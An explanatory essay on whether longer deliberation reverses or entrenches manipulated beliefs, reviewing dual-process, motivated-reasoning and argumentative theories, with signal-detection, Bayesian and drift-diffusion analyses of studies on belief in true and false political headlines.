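# Does Thinking Longer Undo or Entrench a Manipulated Judgment?

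## What it means for thinking to undo or entrench a judgment

Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking, as opposed to quick intuition. Psychologists disagree about whether it frees a person from a misleading influence or helps them defend the judgment that influence produced. Suppose a voter sees a headline on her phone reporting that a senator from the opposing party took money from a foreign government. The headline is false, but it suits her party and she believes it. A friend then asks her to put the phone away and think about the headline for ten minutes.

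Her belief is a manipulated judgment if the influence behind it works whether or not the conclusion is right or is one she would stand by. A headline that persuades her by flattering her party is an example, since it would work equally well with a true story or an invented one. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups: manipulation bypasses a person's reason, tricks the person into a faulty belief or emotion, or applies pressure that falls short of coercion. The definition above is closest to the philosopher Moti Gorin's proposal, quoted in the encyclopedia, that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", though Gorin's wording requires intent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses an "indifference criterion" that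 can also cover unintended manipulation, such as when a chatbot produces persuasive text with no aim of its own. The same paper acknowledges a drawback, which is that generative AI might then count as manipulative by its very nature.

Under this definition, a manipulated judgment does not have to be false. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can mention its 90% survival rate and leave out the equivalent 10% fatality rate, and the operation may still be the right choice. A person can also reach a false belief without being manipulated, for example by trusting a newspaper that made a mistake.

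To find out whether her own judgment is manipulated, the voter could use a widely used test called reflective endorsement, which means checking whether she would still stand by the judgment after thinking it over with relevant information. Byrd (2021), in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, describes reflection as stepping back from a first response and consciously reconsidering it, so reflective endorsement is assent that comes after both steps. In his example, a person deciding how much to donate starts with a sum that feels right, asks "Can I afford to give that much?", and then either keeps the sum or changes it.

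Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the test into a mathematical condition on AI systems that shape what their users want. They write θ_t for a person's preferences at time t and τ for the whole course of the interaction up to a final time T. A quantity D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back on that course with her final preferences, and it is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative. The system must keep D within a set tolerance. The difficulty is that, in the same model, preferences at each step depend on the preferences before them, on what the system did and on how it presented things, so the person who looks back is partly a product of the influence she is assessing. Kanwal and Tran separately call for limits on manipulation and for sound beliefs.

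Using the endorsement test to detect manipulation assumes that reflection tends to expose it. Designers of AI systems already build on something like this assumption. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model leads users through a reflective dialogue before it learns their preferences, and cites consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs gave more stable and revealing answers. But a stable judgment may still be a manipulated one. A person's judgment can be stable because she has examined it and corrected its errors, or because she has spent ten minutes collecting arguments for it. If reflection mostly leads people to collect arguments for the judgments they already hold, manipulated judgments will pass the test. The central question in what follows is whether more thought can be relied on to reverse a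 manipulation.

### Three results of thinking longer

After thinking for ten minutes, the voter may reverse her judgment. She might notice that the headline named no source, or that a scandal this size would have been on every front page, and decide that the headline is false. Her judgment may also stay the same, or it may become entrenched, meaning stronger, more extreme or longer-lasting because she thought about it. For example, she might remember two older stories about the senator, work out a motive, and end up surer than she began. Psychologists who blame belief in false claims on too little thinking expect reversal, while those who believe that people reason to protect their group's beliefs expect entrenchment.

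These results are hard to tell apart in data. If a researcher asks only whether a claim is true or false, a voter who has become entrenched and a voter who has not moved give the same answer twice. Separating them requires a confidence scale or a second visit some days later. Entrenchment also means that the belief hardened because of the thinking, so testing for it requires a comparison with similar people who spent the ten minutes on something else. A belief might harden simply because the person has now seen the claim twice. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since the voter may have reconsidered and reaffirmed her view or may have thought about something else. Byrd warns against inferring that reasoning is reflective just because it is slow.

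Her ten minutes also fall short of the full endorsement test, in which she has relevant information. During those minutes she has only what she already knew, and much of that may have come from sources that favour her party.

### Being a reflective person and reflecting once

Some people habitually check their first response and others seldom do. Researchers study this lasting disposition to deliberate by giving many people a test and comparing how high and low scorers judge headlines. Deliberating on one occasion is different, and researchers study it by changing how much people think about a particular item. For example, they give one group a few seconds and another as long as it likes, then compare the groups.

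Evidence that reflective people judge better does not automatically show that thinking longer improves a judgment. Reflective people may know more about politics or read better newspapers, and if that is why they judge headlines well, ten extra minutes will do little for an unreflective voter who lacks that knowledge. A person with the highest possible score on a reflection test may still accept a headline in one second. Byrd raises a version of this worry about philosophical beliefs, that a person's success on puzzles does not show that she reflected on the belief in question.

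The usual measure of the disposition is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three problems that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b is five cents. Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even for people who get the problem right. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had crossed out 10 cents in favour of 5 and never the reverse. Respondents also did much better on a similar problem with no tempting wrong answer, about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents and differ in price by 13 cents. Of the 3,428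 people who took his test, 33% solved none of the three problems and 17% solved all of them. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* describes a sample in which 68.1% answered ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem and 28.3% answered five.

The score measures more than reflection. Frederick described the CRT as capturing an "ability or disposition" to reflect, which leaves open whether low scorers cannot check their answers or do not bother. The problems also require numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, which researchers measure with separate tests. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* therefore examines whether the CRT predicts good decisions because it measures the checking of intuitions or because it measures calculation. The psychologists Thomson and Oppenheimer wrote a version with no arithmetic, which *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden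 secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* used in a study of clickbait. One of its items asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The answer is second, but most people initially think it is first. Someone who has seen the bat-and-ball problem before can also give the right answer without reflecting.

### Telling true from false, and leaning one way

Whether thinking improves a person's judgment of headlines depends on what counts as improvement. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it mixes discrimination ability, how well a person tells true items from false ones, with response bias, a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* traces the theory to sensory psychology. When the theory is applied to news,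 true items are the signal and false items are the noise. Calling a true headline true is a hit, and calling a false headline true is a false alarm.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person accepts and FA the share of false headlines that she accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

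where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the person leans towards "false", and a negative c that she leans towards "true".

Suppose that three readers each judge 10 true and 10 false headlines.

| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Correct answers out of 20 | d′ | c |
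|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 1 | 14 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Credulous | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Discerning | 9 | 1 | 18 | 2.56 | 0 |

The cautious and credulous readers are both right 70% of the time and tell true from false equally well, but the credulous reader believes five times as many false headlines. Suppose that thinking longer leads her to the cautious reader's answers. She then drops four false beliefs along with four true ones. A study that showed her only the false headlines would record four successful reversals, although her ability to tell true from false has not changed. If thinking had instead led her to the discerning reader's answers, she would have dropped the same four false beliefs and kept the true ones. Researchers can confuse these two changes. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian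 and Higham in which an apparent gain in people's ability to spot misinformation came from a greater readiness to call everything false.

The same arithmetic can measure political bias. Researchers call a headline concordant if it agrees with a person's political side and discordant if it disagrees. Suppose a reader treats 20 concordant headlines as the credulous reader does and 20 discordant ones as the cautious reader does. Over all 40 she accepts 70% of the true headlines and 30% of the false, so her overall c is 0 and she appears unbiased. But her c for concordant headlines differs from her c for discordant ones by 1.28. If that gap is wider among people who score higher on analytic thinking, the pattern is called motivated reflection. The pattern alone cannot establish a motive because, as Sultan and colleagues point out, concordant headlines may also be more familiar, and people tend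 to believe what they have seen before.

### Judgments with an answer key and judgments without one

Researchers can calculate these quantities only if they know which headlines are true, and headlines appeal to them largely because this can be known. Hubeny and colleagues showed each participant 80 headlines, half true and half false, half favouring Democrats and half Republicans, and asked whether each claim was true or false. Knowing the answers lets a researcher tell whether a change of mind corrected a mistake or introduced a new one.

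The answer key has weaknesses. Sultan and colleagues note that false headlines in these studies come mainly from fact-checking organisations and true ones mostly from mainstream outlets, so the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to truth. Most studies also use equal numbers of true and false headlines, which does not match what people see online. And a false headline is only a stand-in for a manipulation, since a reader may accept one for good reasons.

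A value judgment can't be scored against an answer key. If a slanted description has led the voter to think that taxes on inheritance are unjust, no fact-checker can mark her wrong, and there are no hits or false alarms to count. The same is true of the political attitudes that Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) planted in participants in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. A researcher can measure whether such a judgment changed, how strongly the person holds it and how long it lasts, but can't tell from these measurements whether the change was for the better. The way the researcher asks may also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

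For value judgments, then, researchers must either rely on reflective endorsement, whose reliability is in doubt, or assume that thinking does the same for value judgments as it does for judgments about headlines. Byrd doubts a similar assumption in philosophy. He finds it far from obvious that people who overcome a faulty impulse about simple mathematics or logic will also reason better about higher-order questions.

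## What the competing theories predict when people think longer

Whether ten minutes of thought would undo the effect of the false headline about the senator on the voter depends on what thinking does, and psychologists hold at least four views on this. Their predictions differ most clearly when researchers vary both whether a headline is true and whether it suits the reader's party.

### Deliberation as a check on intuition

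Dual-process theory distinguishes intuition, often called System 1, from deliberation, often called System 2. Intuition relies on rough cues, such as how familiar a claim sounds. These cues are often useful but sometimes mislead, and deliberation can override them. In the classical version of the theory, people who accept false claims have mostly failed to deliberate. The lazy-thinking account applies this explanation to fake news.

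Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used this view to predict how deliberation changes belief in headlines. Compared with a quick first response, deliberation should lower belief in false headlines and not change belief in true ones, whether the headlines are concordant or discordant. Partisans may still believe their own side's headlines more readily, but deliberation should not change the size of that gap. In signal detection terms, d′ should rise, while the difference in c between concordant and discordant headlines should stay the same.

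The prediction that thinking longer corrects an intuition assumes that the person has the knowledge to correct it. People who solve the bat-and-ball problem on second thought already know the arithmetic it requires, but a voter who knows nothing about a senator may only apply a poor rule of thumb more diligently.

### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) proposes that goals affect reasoning by changing which beliefs and mental strategies people use. People who want to be accurate use the strategies they consider most appropriate, while people who want to reach a particular conclusion use those most likely to lead to it. But they can reach that conclusion only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

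On Kunda's account, then, more thought has no fixed effect. If the voter wants to be accurate, thinking longer should help her much as the classical view says. If she wants the headline to be true, she can use the ten minutes to build a case for it, and her belief should strengthen as long as she finds material to support it. But if the headline said the senator collected the money in Geneva on a day when she saw him speak in her own town, she would have trouble building that case, and her belief should give way despite her wish. Entrenchment should therefore be most common with claims that are vague or hard to check.

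The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, identifies the directional goal as identity protection, which means forming beliefs that maintain a person's standing in a group united by shared values. He argues that some factual positions, on climate change or gun laws for example, have become badges of membership. An ordinary citizen's belief about such a fact has almost no effect on policy or on the risk itself, so being wrong does her no harm. But if she departs from her group's position, she may lose the support of people she depends on. She therefore benefits from crediting evidence according to how well it fits that position.

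*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) extends this account to deliberation. It argues that people who are good at effortful thinking have every reason to use that skill to protect their identities. This is Motivated System 2 reasoning. Kahan concludes that politically motivated reasoning reflects too much rationality in the individual, even though it is a disaster for a democracy when everyone does it. He also expects people to reason differently as parents or professionals, because a factual mistake in those roles would hurt them.

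Bago and colleagues derived a prediction from this account that conflicts with the classical one. Deliberation should raise belief in concordant headlines and lower belief in discordant ones, whether they are true or false. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* contains a parallel prediction for an experiment with "reason" and "emotion" conditions. False concordant headlines should seem more accurate to people in the reason condition than to those in the emotion condition, and false discordant headlines less accurate.

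Overall discrimination should fall too, even if nobody becomes worse at telling true from false within either kind of headline. If a reader at first judges both kinds by the same standard, and thinking makes her, like the reader in the earlier example, credulous about concordant headlines and cautious about discordant ones, her d′ stays at 1.28 within each kind but falls to about 1.05 across all the headlines.

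In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) question steps in Kahan's argument. They doubt that protecting one's identity is always in one's interest. Vaccine scepticism became a badge of identity in some conservative American groups during the pandemic, and acting on it could be fatal. Their main objection concerns how ability is supposed to increase bias. They reconstruct the mechanism from the study of numeracy and gun control by Kahan and his co-authors, and find that it involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning.

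Their distinction changes what we should expect from extra thinking time. If identity affects only whether a person bothers to think hard, she examines unwelcome evidence closely and accepts welcome evidence without checking it, but she reasons soundly when she does think. Making her spend ten minutes on a welcome false headline would then lead her to correct her belief, as the classical view predicts. If identity instead biases how she weighs evidence while she is thinking, the ten minutes should make her belief worse.

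### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade, which is useful to a species that depends on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation. People who reason in order to persuade look for arguments that support the conclusion they already have, so on this view a one-sided search is a normal part of reasoning. Mercier and Sperber say that this bias also appears when people aren't arguing but expect to have to defend an opinion, and that such reasoning can let erroneous beliefs persist.

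According to The Wilson Quarterly's (2011) summary of the theory, people who go unchallenged settle on the most readily available conclusion, which is often wrong, while in groups the better arguments win out over time. The voter should therefore become more attached to her first judgment if she thinks alone. If she spends the ten minutes with a friend who doubts the headline, she has to answer objections she had no reason to look for.

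Mercier and Sperber's prediction for solitary thought resembles Kahan's when the voter's first reaction follows her party, but differs when it does not. Suppose she at first believes a false headline that embarrasses her own side. Kahan's account implies that she will reason her way out of the belief, because it threatens her standing. The argumentative theory predicts that she will defend it, because it is now her opinion. The argumentative theory also predicts entrenchment when the planted judgment is on a subject with no party line, such as which of two photographs she preferred, while identity protection gives her no reason to resist correction.

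The table shows what each theory predicts when someone thinks longer about a headline after a quick first response. The entries for Kunda and for Mercier and Sperber are inferences from their general claims, since neither theory was originally about news headlines.

| Theory | False, concordant | False, discordant | True, concordant | True, discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical dual-process view | Belief falls | Belief falls | Little change | Little change |
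| Kunda, accuracy goal | Belief falls if the person knows how to check | Belief falls if the person knows how to check | Little change or a rise | Little change or a rise |
| Kunda, directional goal | Belief rises if a justification is available | Belief falls | Belief rises | Belief falls if a justification is available |
| Kahan, Motivated System 2 reasoning | Belief rises | Belief falls | Belief rises | Belief falls |
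| Mercier and Sperber, thinking alone | First answer hardens | First answer hardens | First answer hardens | First answer hardens |
| Mercier and Sperber, discussion with people who disagree | Belief falls | Belief falls | Belief holds or rises | Belief holds or rises |

The classical view and Motivated System 2 reasoning make the same prediction for false discordant headlines, so a study that used only those headlines could not distinguish the two theories. Their predictions differ for false headlines that fit the reader's views and true headlines that conflict with them.

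### Updating by Bayes' rule, with and without a motive

Even with the right headlines, a researcher who sees two parties drift apart cannot conclude that either of them reasoned in a biased way. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, shows why. In its odds form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability a person gave a claim before seeing the evidence, divided by the probability they gave to its being false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 2 and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 should end with odds of 3 to 1.

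Kahan argues that motivated reasoning enters through the likelihood ratio. Bayes's rule covers how to use the ratio but not how to arrive at it. A person who bases it on how well the evidence fits the world will tend towards the truth, but if she bases it on how crediting the evidence would affect her standing in her group, she can apply the rule correctly and never learn. Kahan illustrates this with an experiment in which members of the public judged whether a highly credentialed scientist was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. The researchers varied the position they attributed to the scientist. People were much more inclined to call him an expert when that position matched the prevailing view among those who shared their cultural outlook, which let them report that the experts agreed with them.

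Economists have written the motive into the formula as a separate term. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, considers a person who judges whether a message came from a truthful or a lying source. In logarithms, his model is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (m_T − m_F)

Here m_T is how much the person wants to believe that the message came from the truthful source, m_F is how much she wants to believe that it came from the lying source, and φ is her susceptibility to motives. When φ = 0, the last term is zero and she follows Bayes' rule. Otherwise she behaves as if she had received extra evidence for the answer she prefers.

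Thaler measured the extra term by giving people messages that contained no evidence about whether their source was truthful. About 1,000 Americans gave their median guess on questions such as how crime had changed under Obama, so they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below it. A message then told them which side the answer was on, which a Bayesian would consider equally likely to come from a truthful or an untruthful source. Participants still rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that went against it. If those ratings were evenly spaced around 50%, the motive multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2, a real but modest distortion. Thaler did not vary how long people thought, so the experiment can't show whether deliberation increases φ, reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

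Honest people can also end up further apart. Kahan shows this with six imaginary people who read a study supporting the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3. Ron and Rose had already read it, so their prior odds include it and reading it again doesn't change them.

| Person | Party | Odds before | Odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
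|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 2 : 1 | 6 : 1 | 67% | 86% |
| Dave | Democrat | 10 : 1 | 30 : 1 | 91% | 97% |
| Daphne | Democrat | 0.5 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 | 33% | 60% |
| Rita | Republican | 0.01 : 1 | 0.03 : 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Ron | Republican | 0.1 : 1 | 0.1 : 1 | 9% | 9% |
| Rose | Republican | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 67% | 67% |

The average Democrat moves from 64% to 81%, while the average Republican stays at about 26%, so the gap between the parties grows from 38 points to 55 even though nobody has favoured their own side. Part of the growth comes from Ron and Rose having nothing new to learn, and part comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. Daphne's odds are 50 times Rita's both before and after, but the gap between them grows from 32 points to 57.

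Rita and Daphne move in the same direction. Two people move in opposite directions only if they disagree about which way the evidence points, which can happen without a political motive if they trust different sources. One reader may take a newspaper's report as evidence for a claim, while another, who regards the paper as a propaganda outlet, takes it as evidence against. Someone may also let her existing opinion set the likelihood ratio, which is confirmation bias. According to a Cultural Cognition Project post, a person who does this only in part still learns, but more slowly. Identity can produce the same pattern by shaping both a person's initial opinion and the weight she gives new evidence, so it takes specially designed experiments to distinguish its effect from confirmation bias.

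### Thinking as retrieval

Bayes' rule describes how people should respond to new evidence, and the voter receives none during her ten minutes. She consults her memory. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration and comes from no study. Suppose that thinking brings considerations to mind one at a time, and that each either doubles or halves her odds on the planted claim. A share q of them favour the claim. If she starts at odds O and retrieves n considerations, then on average

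log₂(odds after thinking) = log₂ O + n × (2q − 1)

She begins fairly convinced, with odds of 3 to 1. If q is 0.4, ten considerations double her odds four times and halve them six times, a net of two halvings, so her odds fall to 3 to 4. If q is 0.6, the net change is two doublings, and her odds rise to 12 to 1.

| Considerations retrieved | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
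| 10 | 3 to 4 (43%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 12 to 1 (92%) |
| 20 | 3 to 16 (16%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 48 to 1 (98%) |

Thinking longer amplifies any bias in which memories people retrieve. A voter who draws on slightly sceptical memories escapes the manipulation, while one who draws on slightly favourable memories becomes nearly certain of the manipulated judgment. Another ten considerations push each voter further in the direction she was already moving.

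These figures are average log odds, and individuals would vary widely around them. With q at 0.4 and ten independent considerations, about 63% of people would end up thinking the claim more likely false than true, but about 17% would draw six or more favourable considerations and become surer of it. An experiment could therefore show correction on average while a sizeable minority became entrenched.

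The theories differ about q, the probability that the next consideration a person thinks of supports the claim. The classical view holds that q is below one half for false claims and above it for true ones, at least for people who know something relevant. If System 2 reasoning is motivated, q is above one half for claims that suit the person's group, and higher still for people with more ability. The argumentative theory holds that q is above one half for whatever the person already thinks, until someone else starts supplying considerations. A manipulator may also change q directly. For example, a patient who has heard only about the 90% survival rate will probably think first of people who recovered.

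The arithmetic makes two simplifications that matter. It treats every consideration as new, although the voter formed her opinion of the senator partly from the old stories that now come back to her. Like Ron and Rose, she should give a likelihood ratio of 1 to anything she has already counted. If she counts it again, she will become surer of her opinion without any new evidence, even if she has no wish to believe it. The arithmetic also fixes n in advance, whereas people decide when to stop. In the task described in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants gathered evidence piece by piece and were rewarded for accuracy, but they still stopped sooner when the evidence pointed to the conclusion they wanted.

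### What response times add

The illustration implies that thinking more differs from thinking better, and drift-diffusion models can measure the two separately. These models treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "accurate" and "inaccurate". Researchers fit them to people's answers and response times. The drift rate is how strongly, and in which direction, the evidence pushes the total. The boundary separation is how much evidence a person requires before answering. The starting point is nearer to one boundary when the person initially leans toward that answer. Drift rate corresponds roughly to 2q − 1 in the illustration, boundary separation to n, and starting point to the prior odds.

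According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, wider boundaries lead to slower but more accurate decisions. This holds when the drift is towards the truth. If the accumulated evidence starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has unit size, the odds of ending at "accurate" are e^(v × a), where v is the drift rate towards "accurate" and a is the distance between the boundaries. Suppose a false headline misleads a reader, so that v is 0.5. Doubling a from 2 to 4 raises the chance that she calls it accurate from 73% to 88%. If v is −0.5, so that the drift is towards the truth, the same increase in a lowers the chance from 27% to 12%.

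*Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior* (Lin, Bear and colleagues, 2022) applied such models to one dataset in which 7,066 people from 16 countries rated the accuracy of headlines. People with higher CRT scores, more education or a greater taste for thinking had higher drift rates, meaning that a headline's truth influenced their deliberation more. More attentive people had wider boundaries. These estimates are from a preliminary analysis of 5% of the data, and they only compare different people.

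The other dataset came from an experiment, or rather six of them, with 5,633 participants who said whether they would share each headline. Some had first judged the accuracy of a single headline, a nudge known as an accuracy prompt. The prompt increased drift and left boundary separation unchanged. People did not deliberate more after it, but they gave more weight to accuracy while deliberating. Lin, Pennycook and Rand report the same conclusion in their 2023 paper *Thinking more or thinking differently?*

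This fits the illustration, since people's choices improved because the direction of their thinking changed, not its amount. But it is only a partial test. People may share a headline they doubt because it is funny, so sharing doesn't establish belief. The experiments also didn't make participants more cautious while their evidence was misleading, which is when the illustration predicts entrenchment.

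Initial leanings also matter. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) fitted the same kind of model to decisions about reliable and misleading headlines, and found a larger starting bias towards sharing the misleading ones. Longer thought should overcome a bad starting point if the evidence drifts the right way, but it cannot correct a drift in the wrong direction. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports that people's wishes distort both the starting point and the drift.

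The closest test of the illustration, *Thinking in Vain*, uses a different kind of problem. It studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when a vivid description points elsewhere. Its 151 participants judged which of two groups a person probably belonged to, given the sizes of the groups and a stereotype about each. For most participants, a single evidence signal that gave far too much weight to the stereotype accounted for their choices, confidence and response times. Beucler (2025) likewise fits data from a base-rate task with one biased process of evidence accumulation. These results are difficult to reconcile with the classical view that deliberation brings in a separate and better process.

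*Thinking in Vain* uses the fitted model to predict that extra caution should bring sharply diminishing gains in accuracy. It supports this with a reanalysis of earlier reasoning experiments with 2,428 participants, in which thinking longer did not substantially increase error correction among the most biased people. This persistence is weaker than the entrenchment in the illustration with q at 0.6, where biased people grow more confident in the error as they keep thinking. The participants also had no party to protect, and the problem they were reading included the group sizes that would have corrected them, whereas the voter has to find her correction in her own memory.

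## Are more reflective people better at spotting false headlines?

People who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are better than low scorers at telling true headlines from false ones, including headlines that suit their own party. Party also sways their answers somewhat more than low scorers' answers. Both findings are correlations from studies in which people judged headlines and solved a few puzzles.

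### Invented headlines

Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased*, tested the lazy-thinking account against Motivated System 2 reasoning in two studies with a total of 3,446 Americans from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The January 2017 study had 802 participants and used 15 fabricated headlines taken from the fact-checking site Snopes and 15 accurate ones from mainstream outlets. In each set, five headlines favoured Democrats, five favoured Republicans and five were not political. One fabricated headline claimed that Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night and got physical with two of her staff.

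The headlines looked like Facebook posts, and participants rated the accuracy of each on a four-point scale. They then took a seven-item CRT, made up of reworded versions of Frederick's three problems and four problems without arithmetic. To sort participants by political side, Pennycook and Rand asked which they would choose if they had to pick Clinton or Trump. The other study had 2,644 participants and 24 political headlines, and its data came from the control groups of fact-checking experiments.

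People with higher CRT scores believed fewer of the false headlines that favoured their side, whereas they should believe more if people use deliberation to protect their identities. Among Clinton supporters, the correlation between CRT score and belief in false pro-Democratic headlines was −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. Among Trump supporters judging false pro-Republican headlines, it was −0.08 in the first study, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.14 in the second.

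More reflective people are modestly better at telling true headlines from false ones. CRT score correlated with this ability at 0.27 and 0.22, so it accounts for about 7% and 5% of the differences between people. The correlation shrank only a little when Pennycook and Rand adjusted for age, gender, education and conservatism. It also held when they dropped the headlines that participants had seen before, so high scorers were not simply recognising old stories.

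Pennycook and Rand then asked which headlines reflective people reject. They calculated the correlation between CRT score and belief for each of 44 political headlines, separately for each candidate's supporters. Other people had already rated how likely each headline was to be true. The more plausible the headline, the more positive its correlation with CRT score. Plausibility and that correlation were themselves correlated at 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters. High scorers believed implausible headlines less than low scorers did and plausible ones more. The partisan slant of a headline made no significant difference in this analysis. A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, found a small effect of slant among Trump supporters, in the direction that Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts.

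The role of plausibility limits what these results imply about manipulation. The fabrications that spread in 2016 were mostly far-fetched, and in these materials plausibility was a good guide to truth. Someone who wants to mislead reflective readers can write a plausible falsehood, and these results give no reason to think those readers would reject it.

Participants in both studies were also better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favoured their own side. Pennycook and Rand took this as evidence against motivated reasoning, but it is weaker than it looks, because a voter who follows her own party's news closely may be better at telling its true stories from its false ones while still being too ready to believe both. Supporters of each candidate also tended to rate false headlines that favoured their own side as more accurate than those that favoured the other.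 Pennycook and Rand suggest that the two sides start with different beliefs about what is plausible, which would produce such a gap without motivated reasoning.

### Slanted headlines

A slanted account of a real event gives a motivated reader more room to rationalize than an outright fabrication does, and slanted accounts are more common online. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a biased or misleading way. According to one, Trump had said stupid things on Fox and prosecutors had used them against him within two hours. The event was real, but the headline left out what he had said.

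Ross and colleagues recruited 1,973 participants from Mechanical Turk and from Lucid, a survey company that matches its samples to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. They randomly assigned people to judge the headlines or to say whether they would share them, so the results on belief come from about half the sample. The group judging the headlines was asked whether each one described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way".

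The table gives the correlations between CRT score and belief in true and false political headlines in both papers. A negative number means that people with higher scores tended to believe those headlines less.

| Sample | Preferred candidate | False, concordant | False, discordant | True, concordant | True, discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand, first study | Clinton | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
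| Pennycook and Rand, first study | Trump | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Pennycook and Rand, second study | Clinton | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pennycook and Rand, second study | Trump | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Ross and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Clinton | −0.36 | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Ross and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Trump | −0.35 | −0.50 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Ross and colleagues, Lucid | Clinton | −0.21 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
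| Ross and colleagues, Lucid | Trump | −0.11 | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

No group showed the pattern that Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts, in which more reflective people are more likely to believe false headlines that favour their own side. On Mechanical Turk, however, reflective Trump supporters were less likely than unreflective ones to believe true headlines that favoured Democrats, and more likely to believe true headlines that favoured Republicans. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this fits Motivated System 2 reasoning, though only for Republicans. They had not planned to test for a difference between the parties, and the same pattern in the Lucid sample was not statistically significant.

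Reflective Clinton supporters were more sceptical than unreflective ones of headlines with a pro-Republican slant (−0.26 and −0.25 in the two samples), but not significantly more sceptical of headlines with a pro-Democratic slant (−0.04 and −0.10). Reflective Trump supporters were more sceptical of slant in both directions. Slanted headlines are closer to everyday manipulation than fabricated ones, so it is worrying that reflectiveness gave Clinton supporters little protection against slant that favoured their side, though it did not make them more credulous.

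### Where the CRT counts for less

*Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) compared the CRT with other possible predictors of how well people tell true headlines from false ones. Its 2,622 American participants judged a standardised set of ten real headlines and ten false ones written by GPT-2, an early language model. They also completed a measure of actively open-minded thinking, which is how far people endorse standards such as looking for reasons why they might be wrong. Open-mindedness correlated with the ability to tell true from false at 0.43, political conservatism at −0.34, numeracy at 0.25 and the CRT at only 0.15. When all four were analysed together, the CRT predicted that ability in only one of the eight versions of the questionnaire.

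Roozenbeek and colleagues take this as support for an "integrative" account, in which partisanship and a bias towards one's own opinions matter alongside analytic skill. They cite Gawronski and Van Bavel, among others, for the view that partisanship predicts how well people detect false news. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the CRT, because the study used a three-item version with low reliability. It also provides little evidence about Motivated System 2 reasoning, because the headline set's developers had removed items whose political slant distorted the measurement. But the result fits the earlier illustration of thinking as retrieval. Looking for reasons why one might be wrong changes which considerations come to mind, and skill at puzzles does not necessarily do that.

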